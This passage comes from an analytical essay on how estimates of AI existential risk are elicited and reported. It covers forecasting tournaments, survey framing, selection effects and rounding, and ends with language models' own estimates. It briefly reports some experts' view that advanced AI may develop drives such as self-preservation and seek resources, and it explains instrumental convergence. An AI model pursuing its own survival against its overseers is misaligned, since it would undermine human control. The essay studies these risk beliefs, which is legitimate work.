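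If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. The risks surely overlap, so the real total would be lower, but even that lower total is hard to reconcile with the panel's forecasts. The panel's experts gave their smaller event a 62 per cent chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16 per cent chance by 2031.

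The Delphi study's definition of catastrophe probably explains much of the difference. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, an outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The third criterion allowed experts to count a lasting loss of public trust, which members of the panel could not do. People may also give a higher total probability when they rate 24 dangers separately than when they rate them together.

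### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. In the first stage, everyone forecast alone. In the second, superforecasters and experts discussed their forecasts within their own groups. In the third, the organisers put them into mixed teams. In the fourth, participants read another team's summary of its reasoning before settling on their final forecasts.

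Participants voted on whose comments and explanations had helped them most, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do the same for forecasts about 2100, so participants gave their own view on those questions without a reward, then predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say for a reward.

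The organisers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent.

Four months of argument brought the two groups only slightly closer. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that the medians in the first, private stage had been 0.5 per cent for superforecasters and 6 per cent for AI experts. The gap in percentage points halved by the end, but the AI experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, compared with twelve times at the start. The experts' median may have fallen partly because of who dropped out, rather than through persuasion. A comment below the Forecasting Research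 Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the dropout rates as 51 per cent for experts and 19 per cent for superforecasters.

Karger recalled unproductive exchanges in which an expert would cite the estimate in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views. The two groups were later about equally accurate on 38 short-run questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their records don't show which group to believe about 2100.

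Estimates also varied enormously around each group's median. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about AI extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave figures between one in a thousand and near certainty. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that, even excluding everyone who answered exactly zero, one forecaster in twenty put the yearly risk of AI extinction at about 1 in 80 million or less, which is roughly one in a million by 2100. Another one in twenty put the risk by 2100 at 37 per cent or more.

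With a spread like this, the median is a poor guide both to what a randomly chosen participant believes and to the mean. If 99 people say one in a million and one person says 50 per cent, the median is one in a million and the mean is 0.5 per cent. A policymaker who multiplies the probability by the number of lives at stake would get a figure 5,000 times higher with the mean than with the median.

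The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller study of 22 people, some sceptical about AI risk and others concerned. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 25 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.1 per cent. Yet both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by then. When the organisers extended the deadline to a thousand years and also counted large falls in population or wellbeing, the medians rose to 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

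The sceptics' estimates rose from 0.1 to 30 per cent even though their views had not changed. An interviewer who asked one of them for a p(doom) without giving a deadline could have heard either number. The study suggests that some disputes between AI leaders and their critics are about timing, although a government would still care a great deal whether the danger was ten or five hundred years away.

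### Percentages and odds

For comparison with the specialists, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates online. When first asked for percentages, they gave median answers of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure lies between those of the superforecasters and the AI experts, and Karger said he had wondered at first whether the tournament had taught the researchers anything that a survey of "random people on the internet" couldn't.

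The researchers then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different format. They showed respondents a list of ten events with known probabilities, including tossing tails with a fair coin (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

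| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both medians fell by a factor of nearly a million. (Some later accounts compare the 5 per cent with the 1 in 30 million, but the first figure is for all causes and the second is for AI alone.) In a world of 8 billion people, a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction amounts to fewer than 300 expected deaths, which is a smaller toll than that of bee stings. A 2 per cent chance amounts to 160 million expected deaths, which would justify one of the largest public programmes in history.

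The second set of answers doesn't necessarily show what people really think. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger said these people might be badly calibrated, or might be trying to convey that they considered the risk very low. Either way, they were taking the number from the list. Most plausibly, many members of the public believe something like "very unlikely, but not impossible" and have no particular number in mind until someone gives them a scale.

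When asked for a percentage, such a person is likely to answer with a whole number from 1 to 99, because anything smaller requires a decimal point and some zeros. All the probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 30 million, a 300,000-fold range, fall in the first hundredth of the scale. Everyday experience adds to the effect, since people see percentages in election forecasts and weather reports, where most values are well above 1, but see odds in connection with lotteries and lightning. An answer of 1% or 2% therefore feels like the bottom of the scale, even though 2% is the same as 1 in 50, which looks alarmingly high beside a list of rare events.

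The experiment changed the format and supplied examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Other research suggests that the format matters. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (Dickson, Espa and colleagues, 2024) describes a "1-in-X bias", in which a 1 in 200 chance of catching a disease feels higher than the same chance in another format. Someone who wanted to express a small risk in this format would therefore pick a larger X. But the format alone seems very unlikely to change an answer by a factor of 600,000, and the follow-up shows that the examples had a strong influence. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed separating the effects of format and examples by giving some people rare examples in percentages and others common examples in odds.

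Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and her first guess was below one in a million. He told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because Rodriguez knew something about how the two dangers compare. Most people don't know how the chance of AI extinction compares with the chance of death by lightning, so the lightning figure may only act as an anchor, a number that pulls their answer towards it.

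The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris wrote in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023) that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but overestimate its probability once asked to think about it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this observation in 1979. Someone driving to work doesn't think about a bridge collapsing. If an interviewer asks about it, they imagine how it might happen, and an event that is easy to imagine seems more probable. A question about p(doom) therefore changes the belief it is meant to measure, and asking again won't reveal what the person believed before.

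These effects explain an answer of 1 or 2 per cent better than one of 25. A leader who thought the risk was one in a million and chose the lowest convenient percentage would say 1. Amodei skipped the whole lower part of the scale, so he was probably expressing something stronger than "not impossible". Hubinger probably was too when he said "more than 10 per cent". The scale gives more reason to doubt Mann's range of 0 to 10 per cent, because that range would fit a belief of one in a million as well as one of 8 per cent.

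### Are experts less affected?

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, suggested that the wording may have affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem agreed but replied that, given a drop of six orders of magnitude, a much smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by only a factor of 1,000, their 3 per cent would become 1 in 33,000.

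Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, and nobody seems to have published such a test since. The best evidence is therefore indirect and mixed.

The specialists did use very small numbers when they thought them appropriate. In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, and the median AI expert put it at 0.02 per cent. In 2026 the panel's experts gave 0.08 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow. These respondents weren't confined to whole percentages. A list of examples could still influence them, but their higher figures for 2100 look more like a judgement than a product of the scale.

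Other evidence, however, suggests that wording strongly affects experts' forecasts of AI progress. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues. They gave random subsets of the researchers different versions of some questions, so any large difference between the answers had to come from the wording.

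One version asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Another version asked the same about every *occupation*, and the 50 per cent date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The researchers asked about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about examples may have made them more cautious.

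The form of the answer also mattered. Researchers who were given a probability and asked for a number of years put a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away. Those who were given a number of years and asked for a probability gave answers that implied 34 years. The difference between the two formats, 17 years, is larger than the 13 years by which the forecast for tasks had moved closer since the previous survey, in a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

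Grace and colleagues also worded the question about catastrophe in several ways. Depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median was therefore below 10 per cent for one wording and at least 10 per cent for another. That difference is modest compared with the public's factor of 600,000, but all the researchers answered in percentages, so the comparison doesn't show how asking for odds would have affected their answers.

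Like the tournament's experts, AI leaders have thought about the question for years. Once a leader has said 25 per cent in public, a new wording is also unlikely to change their answer much, because they can repeat the number. But this stability doesn't show that framing had no effect on the first answer. Someone who first heard colleagues discuss p(doom) in percentages, with 10 and 20 as typical values, might have settled on a figure in that range and never had reason to express it in another form.

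### Who chooses to answer

Answers vary even more between the groups surveyed than between wordings of the question. The table covers three of these groups from 2022 and two from 2026, all of which answered questions about extinction or something close to it.

| Group | People | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience of a talk at Harvard, March 2026 | 89 | AI development that nobody impedes causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 70% |
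| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity before 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 29 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| College graduates, in percentages, 2022 | 912 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 88 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). People answered the same questionnaire before and after a talk, a conversation and a discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 70 per cent was the median afterwards. They had chosen to attend, and had just heard the case for alarm from Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study. The question also excluded any chance that governments or companies would intervene. The figure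 is therefore very weak evidence about the risk, although it is good evidence of what such an audience thinks after such an event.

The safety leaders were attending a summit on existential risk, and 59 of them allowed the organisers to publish their answers. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with half between 14 and 50. The organisers acknowledged that people who consider the risk negligible rarely choose to work on reducing it. The respondents also disagreed about what the question meant. One put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another wouldn't count a future without humans as disempowerment if human preferences continued to shape it.

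Their median equals Amodei's 25 per cent. Amodei belongs to much the same community, so the agreement shows only that his figure is typical of people who work on AI risk.

Selection matters even in surveys that aim for a cross-section of a profession, because most people don't reply. Suppose that of 1,000 researchers, 600 put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1 per cent, 240 at 10 per cent and 160 at 30 per cent, so the median is 1 per cent. All of them receive a questionnaire about the risk, and the more worried researchers are more likely to complete it. If 5 per cent of the first group reply, 15 per cent of the second and 30 per cent of the third, the organisers receive 30, 36 and 48 answers. The median of those answers is 10 per cent, ten times the median for all 1,000 researchers.

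The overall response rate of 11 per cent in this example is realistic. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people and received 111 replies, a rate of about 10 per cent. Of those who replied, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The share among all 1,090 could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, to 98 per cent, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone aren't enough to rule them out.

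Field wanted to know why experts disagree, so instead of asking for probabilities, he asked how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that humans can control and switch off, while people in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

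Field suggests that experts might worry more if they understood these ideas better. He may be right, but the survey fits the reverse explanation equally well, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. His results also show that a truthful headline can mislead by reporting only one answer. In the first round, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

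In the 2022 tournament, the selection of participants may have pushed estimates both up and down. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. This may be why the tournament's experts gave 12 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2100 without assuming any scenario, while the broader panel of 2026 gave 10 per cent assuming rapid progress. But Karger thought the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend dozens of hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned him down because they considered the risks too small to be interesting, and their absence would have raised the superforecasters' median.

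The public's estimates also vary widely. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that in its earlier work the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15 per cent, compared with the college graduates' 2 per cent. Yet the most common answer was about 1 per cent. Many people thought extinction very unlikely, but the other answers were spread widely enough to raise the median to 15 per cent.

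AI leaders are an extreme case of selection. People certain of disaster would mostly refuse to build the technology, and many of the leaders founded their companies because they thought AI was unusually important and dangerous. Journalists quote the leaders who are willing to give a figure. Altman, Hassabis and Ibrahim have declined to, so nobody knows whether the quoted range of 10 to 25 per cent is typical of all leaders or only of those who give one.

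### An interview and a structured elicitation

Karger gave an example of someone having to produce a number on the spot. A New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger remembered it, Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe around 15%.

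Khan apparently meant 15 per cent to sound optimistic, but it was about 40 times the median superforecaster's estimate. A listener would have concluded from her words alone that she wasn't very worried, and from her number alone that she was.

Amodei's September 2025 exchange with Jim VandeHei followed the same pattern as most interviews. The 2022 tournament differed from that pattern at nearly every step.

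| Step | Amodei on stage | The 2022 tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the event | VandeHei asked about "disaster", and Amodei answered about things going "really, really badly" | The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people alive |
| Setting a deadline | None | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Giving a first answer | In front of an audience | In private |
| Hearing other views | None | Two stages of team discussion, then a summary from another team |
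| Rewarding good answers | None | Prizes for useful explanations and for predicting other groups' answers |
| Revising | None | In each later stage |

The first two steps make answers comparable. If two participants in the tournament gave different figures for 2100, they disagreed about the world, or at least about how to turn a belief into a number. Readers can't draw that conclusion from Amodei's and Mann's figures.

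Collecting a private first answer prevents people from copying one another. It also records each person's independent view. Hinton had to reconstruct his when he explained why he usually says 10 to 20 per cent. In the tournament, researchers could compare each person's first and last figures to see how much discussion had changed their estimate. When a leader states a figure on stage, the audience hears only the result of any earlier discussions.

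Rewards appear to improve accuracy. In another experiment, the institute divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-run questions. The first group stated their views, the second could earn money for accuracy, and the third could earn money for predicting what a panel of superforecasters would say. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first. Like the first group, an AI leader in an interview isn't paid for accuracy, but the audience may reward some answers more than others.

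A structured procedure can also include checks that an interviewer rarely has time for. Stan Pinsent, a reader of the institute's plans for a second tournament, suggested asking people first for an order of magnitude, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact number. He also suggested showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise those answers. Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 15 per cent chance could be shown that this is about the chance of rolling a particular number on a die. Khan might have stood by her figure, or she might have realised she meant something closer to 1 in 1,000.

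The tournament's participants had months to think and still disagreed by many orders of magnitude. Those who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk, which could mean that they had better judgement or only that they were closer to the average opinion. Karger said researchers don't yet know whether people answer questions about small probabilities better when they think hard or when they give the first number that comes to mind.

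## What does a round number such as 10 or 25 per cent reveal?

The first number that comes to mind is usually a round one. Most of the figures AI leaders have given in public are multiples of 5, and journalists most often repeat 10, 20 and 25 per cent. Survey respondents also bunch their probabilities at round values, which researchers call heaping.

The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks for the percentage chance of various future events. One of its questions has something in common with p(doom), because it concerns a national disaster, an economic depression in the United States within ten years. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, counted about 50,000 responses to it. (The Journal of Econometrics published the final version of their paper in 2022.)

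| Chance of a depression within ten years | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| 50 | 23.4% |
| 10, 20, 80 or 90 | 22.8% |
| 30, 40, 60 or 70 | 17.0% |
| 0 or 100 | 14.8% |
| 25 or 75 | 8.3% |
| 5, 15, 85 or 95 | 4.1% |
| 35, 45, 55 or 65 | 1.4% |
| Any other number | 1.2% |
| No answer | 6.9% |

Respondents could choose any whole number from 0 to 100, but about 79 in 80 answers were multiples of 5. On average, 25 and 75 each drew about twelve times as many answers as 35, 45, 55 or 65 did.

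Practised forecasters also favour round numbers, though less strongly. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) examined 888,328 forecasts of world events from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. Multiples of 10 made up 49 per cent of the forecasts, and other multiples of 5 another 25 per cent. If the forecasters had used all whole numbers equally, only about a fifth of the forecasts would have been multiples of 5.

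### Inferring a person's rounding habit

A single answer can't show how far someone rounded. A person who says 30 per cent may mean exactly that, or anything from 25 to 35. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) proposed looking at the same person's answers to other questions. Someone who only says 0, 50 or 100 presumably rounds very coarsely, while someone who has said 3 per cent elsewhere can evidently answer to the nearest percentage point.

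Their rule sorts people by the most precise answer they give. If all of a person's answers are multiples of 10, and at least one is not 0, 50 or 100, the researcher treats that person as rounding to the nearest 10. If one answer were 35, the researcher would treat the same person as rounding to the nearest 5. The researcher then replaces each answer with the range of beliefs that could round to it, so 30 becomes 25 to 35 for someone who rounds to tens and 27.5 to 32.5 for someone who rounds to fives.

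Giustinelli and colleagues applied this idea to seven waves of the survey, with an average of 107 answers per person. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5 per cent did the opposite. They therefore inferred two rounding habits for each person, one for the middle of the scale and one for the tails (below 25 and above 75).

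A respondent might answer 5, 30, 60 and 85 per cent to four questions about personal finances. The original rule would treat all four answers as rounded to the nearest 5. The newer rule assumes rounding to the nearest 5 towards the ends of the scale and to the nearest 10 in the middle, so 5 becomes 2.5 to 7.5 but 30 becomes 25 to 35. It also requires two finely rounded answers as evidence that a person rounds finely, because an interval that is too narrow may exclude the person's belief, whereas one that is too wide still contains it.

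These rounding habits are fairly stable. Between survey waves two years apart, about 80 per cent of respondents stayed in the same rounding category or moved to an adjacent one. More educated people tended to round less, which suggests that AI leaders might round less than the average respondent.

Christiano is one of the few leaders with enough public answers for the method. His figures below 25 per cent include 4, 9, 11 and 22, so under the rule he would count as rounding to the nearest 1 per cent in that range. His 15 per cent chance of losing control of AI within three years would then become 14.5 to 15.5 per cent. But the method infers how precisely a person reports a belief, and the belief itself can be much less precise. Christiano told readers in 2023 to treat his figures as having half a significant digit, and at least one of his unround numbers, 46 per cent, was the sum of three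 others.

Amodei has given too few figures for us to tell how he rounds. His 25 per cent could mean anything from 12.5 to 37.5 per cent if he rounds to the nearest quarter, or from 22.5 to 27.5 per cent if he rounds to the nearest multiple of five.

### How much a round figure leaves open

These intervals are wide when expressed as odds. If "10 per cent" means anything from 5 to 15 per cent, the odds at the top of the interval (3 to 17) are about 3.4 times those at the bottom (1 to 19). If a speaker who thinks in quarters says "25 per cent", the interval runs from 12.5 to 37.5 per cent, and the odds at the top (3 to 5) are 4.2 times those at the bottom (1 to 7).

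| Stated figure | Speaker rounds to the nearest | Possible belief | Ratio of the odds at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 7.5 to 12.5% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 to 15% | 3.4 |
| 25% | 5 | 22.5 to 27.5% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 25 | 12.5 to 37.5% | 4.2 |

In the earlier invented example of a winter, hearing the wind-watcher say "40 per cent" doubled a listener's odds of snow. Coarse rounding can therefore leave a gap in the odds that is larger than the change a fairly informative forecast would produce.

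The intervals behind different round numbers also overlap. Someone who believes 14 per cent will say 10 if they round to tens and 25 if they round to quarters, so two leaders who give those figures might hold the same belief. Rounding can also exaggerate a small difference. Giustinelli and colleagues give the example of two people who put their chances of living past 75 at 37 and 38 per cent. If both round to quarters, one will say 25 and the other 50, and a researcher who takes the answers literally will think one is twice as confident as the other.

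Rounding distorts small probabilities the most. Suppose one executive believes the chance of extinction is 1 in 100 and another believes it is 1 in 10,000. Rounded to the nearest whole per cent, these are 1 and 0. Rounded to the nearest 5 per cent, both are 0. People who take the danger at all seriously may be reluctant to say zero, so both executives might say "1 per cent" or "above zero".

Estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 are less than one percentage point apart, but their odds differ by a factor of 101. If evidence moved someone from the first estimate to the second, further evidence of the same strength would move them to slightly above 50 per cent. Rounding to the nearest 10 per cent would have hidden the main disagreement in the 2022 tournament, because the AI experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would both have become zero.

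Asking for odds avoids this problem but, as the survey of college graduates showed, can distort answers in other ways. Speakers could instead round to the nearest power of ten. Christiano's "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" does much the same, covering everything above about 3.2 per cent, the geometric mean of 1 and 10. A plain "10 per cent" rounded this way would cover 3.2 to 32 per cent. That is much wider than 5 to 15, but it would at least distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000.

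### "Fifty-fifty" and "10 per cent"

The most common answer about a depression, 50 per cent, is also the hardest to interpret. In conversation, "fifty-fifty" can mean "I don't know", and the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that some survey respondents use 50 the same way.

In the 2008 Health and Retirement Study, when people gave a 50 per cent chance that shares would gain value over the next year, the interviewer asked whether they thought a gain and a loss equally likely or were just unsure. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, reports that 62 per cent of them said they were unsure.

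Gouret also devised a way to detect empty answers without a follow-up question. He used a survey from 1999 to 2001 in which people gave the lowest and highest amounts that a $1,000 investment in a share fund might be worth after a year, and then the chance that it would be worth more than specified amounts. Someone whose lowest amount is $600 should be nearly certain that the investment will be worth more than $500. If they say 50 per cent, their answer bears little relation to the lowest amount they gave.

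By this test, at least 55 to 70 per cent of the 50s conveyed no information, depending on the survey wave. The 50s made up only 60 to 65 per cent of the answers that failed the test, and most of the others were also round, mainly multiples of 10 and 5. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, again found that most of the 50s and many multiples of 10 were very coarsely rounded.

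People with no clear view about the chance of catastrophe plausibly say 10 per cent where, on other subjects, they would say "fifty-fifty". Fifty would be an odd choice for them, because a 50 per cent chance of disaster sounds like a strong and alarming opinion. Someone who means "probably not, but I can't rule it out" needs a lower number, and 10 is an obvious candidate. Axios's remark that 10 per cent can be laboratory shorthand for enormous uncertainty also suggests this. Gouret's results show that multiples of 10 can be uninformative, but not that people use 10 as a set phrase.

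If a speaker uses a round number as a set phrase, it should stay the same when the question changes, so they might give 10 per cent for the next year, the next decade and the next century. Christiano's figures from September 2026 did change, from 4 per cent for one year to 15 per cent for three. Most other leaders have never given figures for two deadlines, so nobody can check whether theirs would change. An interviewer could ask them the survey's follow-up question, whether they mean about one chance in ten or are just unsure. Hinton has more or less answered that question by calling all such estimates wild guesses.

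A listener would learn a little even from an estimate of 10 per cent given by someone who meant "I don't know", because a person confident that the danger was negligible would be unlikely to choose that number.

### Why people round

A round number does not necessarily mean that the speaker is uncertain. *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys* (Dovern and Glas, 2025) examines the reasons people give for rounding. It uses a July 2024 survey in which the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, asked households to divide 100 per cent among several ranges of inflation for the coming year. Of 2,972 households, 92 per cent used only multiples of 5.

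The survey then asked households that gave round numbers what their main reason was, and 2,174 replied. Only 14 per cent said they were uncertain, while 41 per cent said the round values were what they expected. Another 24 per cent said they wanted to simplify their answer, and about 7 per cent said they wanted to save time.

Dovern and Glas acknowledge that people may not know why they rounded, or may insist afterwards that the round number was exactly what they meant. They also found that households with rounder answers tended to be more uncertain about inflation, as measured by how widely they spread their probabilities. But those who said they rounded because they were uncertain were no more uncertain than the other rounders. The survey format may also have encouraged rounding, since answers that must add up to 100 are easier to give in round numbers. Amodei, speaking on stage, also gave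 two figures that had to add up to 100, 25 and 75 per cent.

Professional economists have more data and more practice, but they also round their probabilities heavily. *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters* (Clements, 2021) covers 127 people who regularly answered a quarterly survey about the US economy between 1981 and 2019. They hardly rounded their forecasts of inflation and unemployment, but 85 per cent of the probabilities they gave for the economy shrinking in the current quarter were multiples of 5, and more than half were multiples of 10.

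If these economists rounded to express uncertainty, they should have rounded more when they looked further ahead. The share of forecasts that were multiples of 5 rose only from 85 per cent at short range to 88 per cent a year ahead. But many of the short-range forecasts were zero, which may be a confident judgement instead of a rounded one. Without the zeros, the share rose from 64 to 83 per cent. Even so, Clements found little sign overall that forecasters who felt more uncertain rounded more.

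Amodei's round figure of 25 per cent is weak evidence that he was guessing, because an economist with a detailed model of the economy might also say 25. A leader can also be vague for strategic reasons, but we can't tell how often from surveys of households and economists.

A range expresses uncertainty better than a single figure, and Giustinelli and colleagues recommend letting survey respondents give one. Some AI leaders have given ranges. The odds at the top of Legg's range of 5 to 50 per cent are 19 times those at the bottom, a far wider spread than anyone would infer from a single round figure. For Amodei's earlier range of 10 to 25 per cent, the ratio is 3. When he later said just "25 per cent", he left out the range, which had been listeners' only direct evidence of how unsure he was.

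### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues measured how much rounding reduces the accuracy of forecasts. After the outcomes were known, they divided the scale from 0 to 100 into equal bins, moved each forecast to the midpoint of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores. With two bins, every forecast below 50 per cent becomes 25 and every forecast above it becomes 75. With three, the only possible forecasts are 16.7, 50 and 83.3 per cent, which roughly correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. Seven bins correspond to a scale of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain" that US intelligence analysts have used.

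The table shows the average percentage rise in the Brier score across 380 questions, with the median in brackets. A higher Brier score means lower accuracy.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15% (9.9%) |
| All forecasters | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236% (54.7%) | 562% (142%) |

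The superforecasters lost far more because their original scores were very low, so even a small error was large in proportion. Suppose a superforecaster gives 2 per cent to an event that doesn't happen. In the version of the Brier score used for the snow forecasts, that forecast scores 0.0004. Rounding to seven bins changes the forecast to 7.1 per cent and raises the score to 0.0051, about thirteen times as high.

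The difference in skill is clearest at the bottom of the scale. When Friedman and colleagues coarsened only the forecasts below about 14 per cent, using seven bins, the superforecasters' scores worsened by 86 per cent on average. Scores for all forecasters worsened by an average of 3 per cent, and at the median they improved slightly. Fine distinctions between small probabilities are valuable from someone who can tell a 2 per cent event from a 7 per cent one, but most people in the tournament couldn't do this reliably.

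By a conservative statistical test, the average superforecaster could usefully divide the probability scale into about 11 bins, each about 9 percentage points wide. If AI leaders were equally skilled, rounding to the nearest 10 per cent would lose little accuracy except when their probabilities were very small, while rounding to the nearest 25 per cent would lose more.

Clements's results also suggest that moderate rounding is fairly harmless. The economists who rounded more were less accurate, but when he simulated the effect of rounding on good forecasts, rounding explained very little of the inaccuracy. These economists would apparently have been less accurate even without rounding.

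A verbal estimate can lose more information than a round number. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. The officer who wrote those words had expected readers to understand them as "not too good". Altman's "big enough to take seriously" is at least as easy to misunderstand, and much easier to misunderstand than a rounded 25 per cent.

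It isn't clear how far the tournament's results apply to AI catastrophe. Its forecasts looked an average of 76 days ahead, and Friedman and colleagues caution that their data can't describe forecasts over several years. Precision was useful in the tournament because forecasters faced hundreds of questions, and the events they considered slightly more likely happened slightly more often. With a single distant event, nobody can check whether a person who says 12 per cent knows more than a person who says 10 per cent.

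Rounding is a smaller problem than disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median odds of extinction from AI were about eight times the superforecasters'. Even the widest interval for Amodei's 25 per cent covers only about half that factor. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain if every leader gave a figure to two decimal places.

### The same 10 per cent from 241 language models

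*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports answers from 241 language models made by 33 developers. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked the models a question from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The prompt allowed as many decimal places as needed.

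The models' median estimate was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

A median of exactly 10.0 suggests heaping but doesn't prove it. Many models returning 10 every time would produce that median, but a smooth spread of answers could also produce it by chance. Kauk ran each model five times and analysed the average, and he doesn't report how many of the individual answers were round. A model that returned 5, 5, 10, 10 and 10 would average 8, so round answers can produce an unround average. Kauk has put the raw replies online, so anyone can count the round ones.

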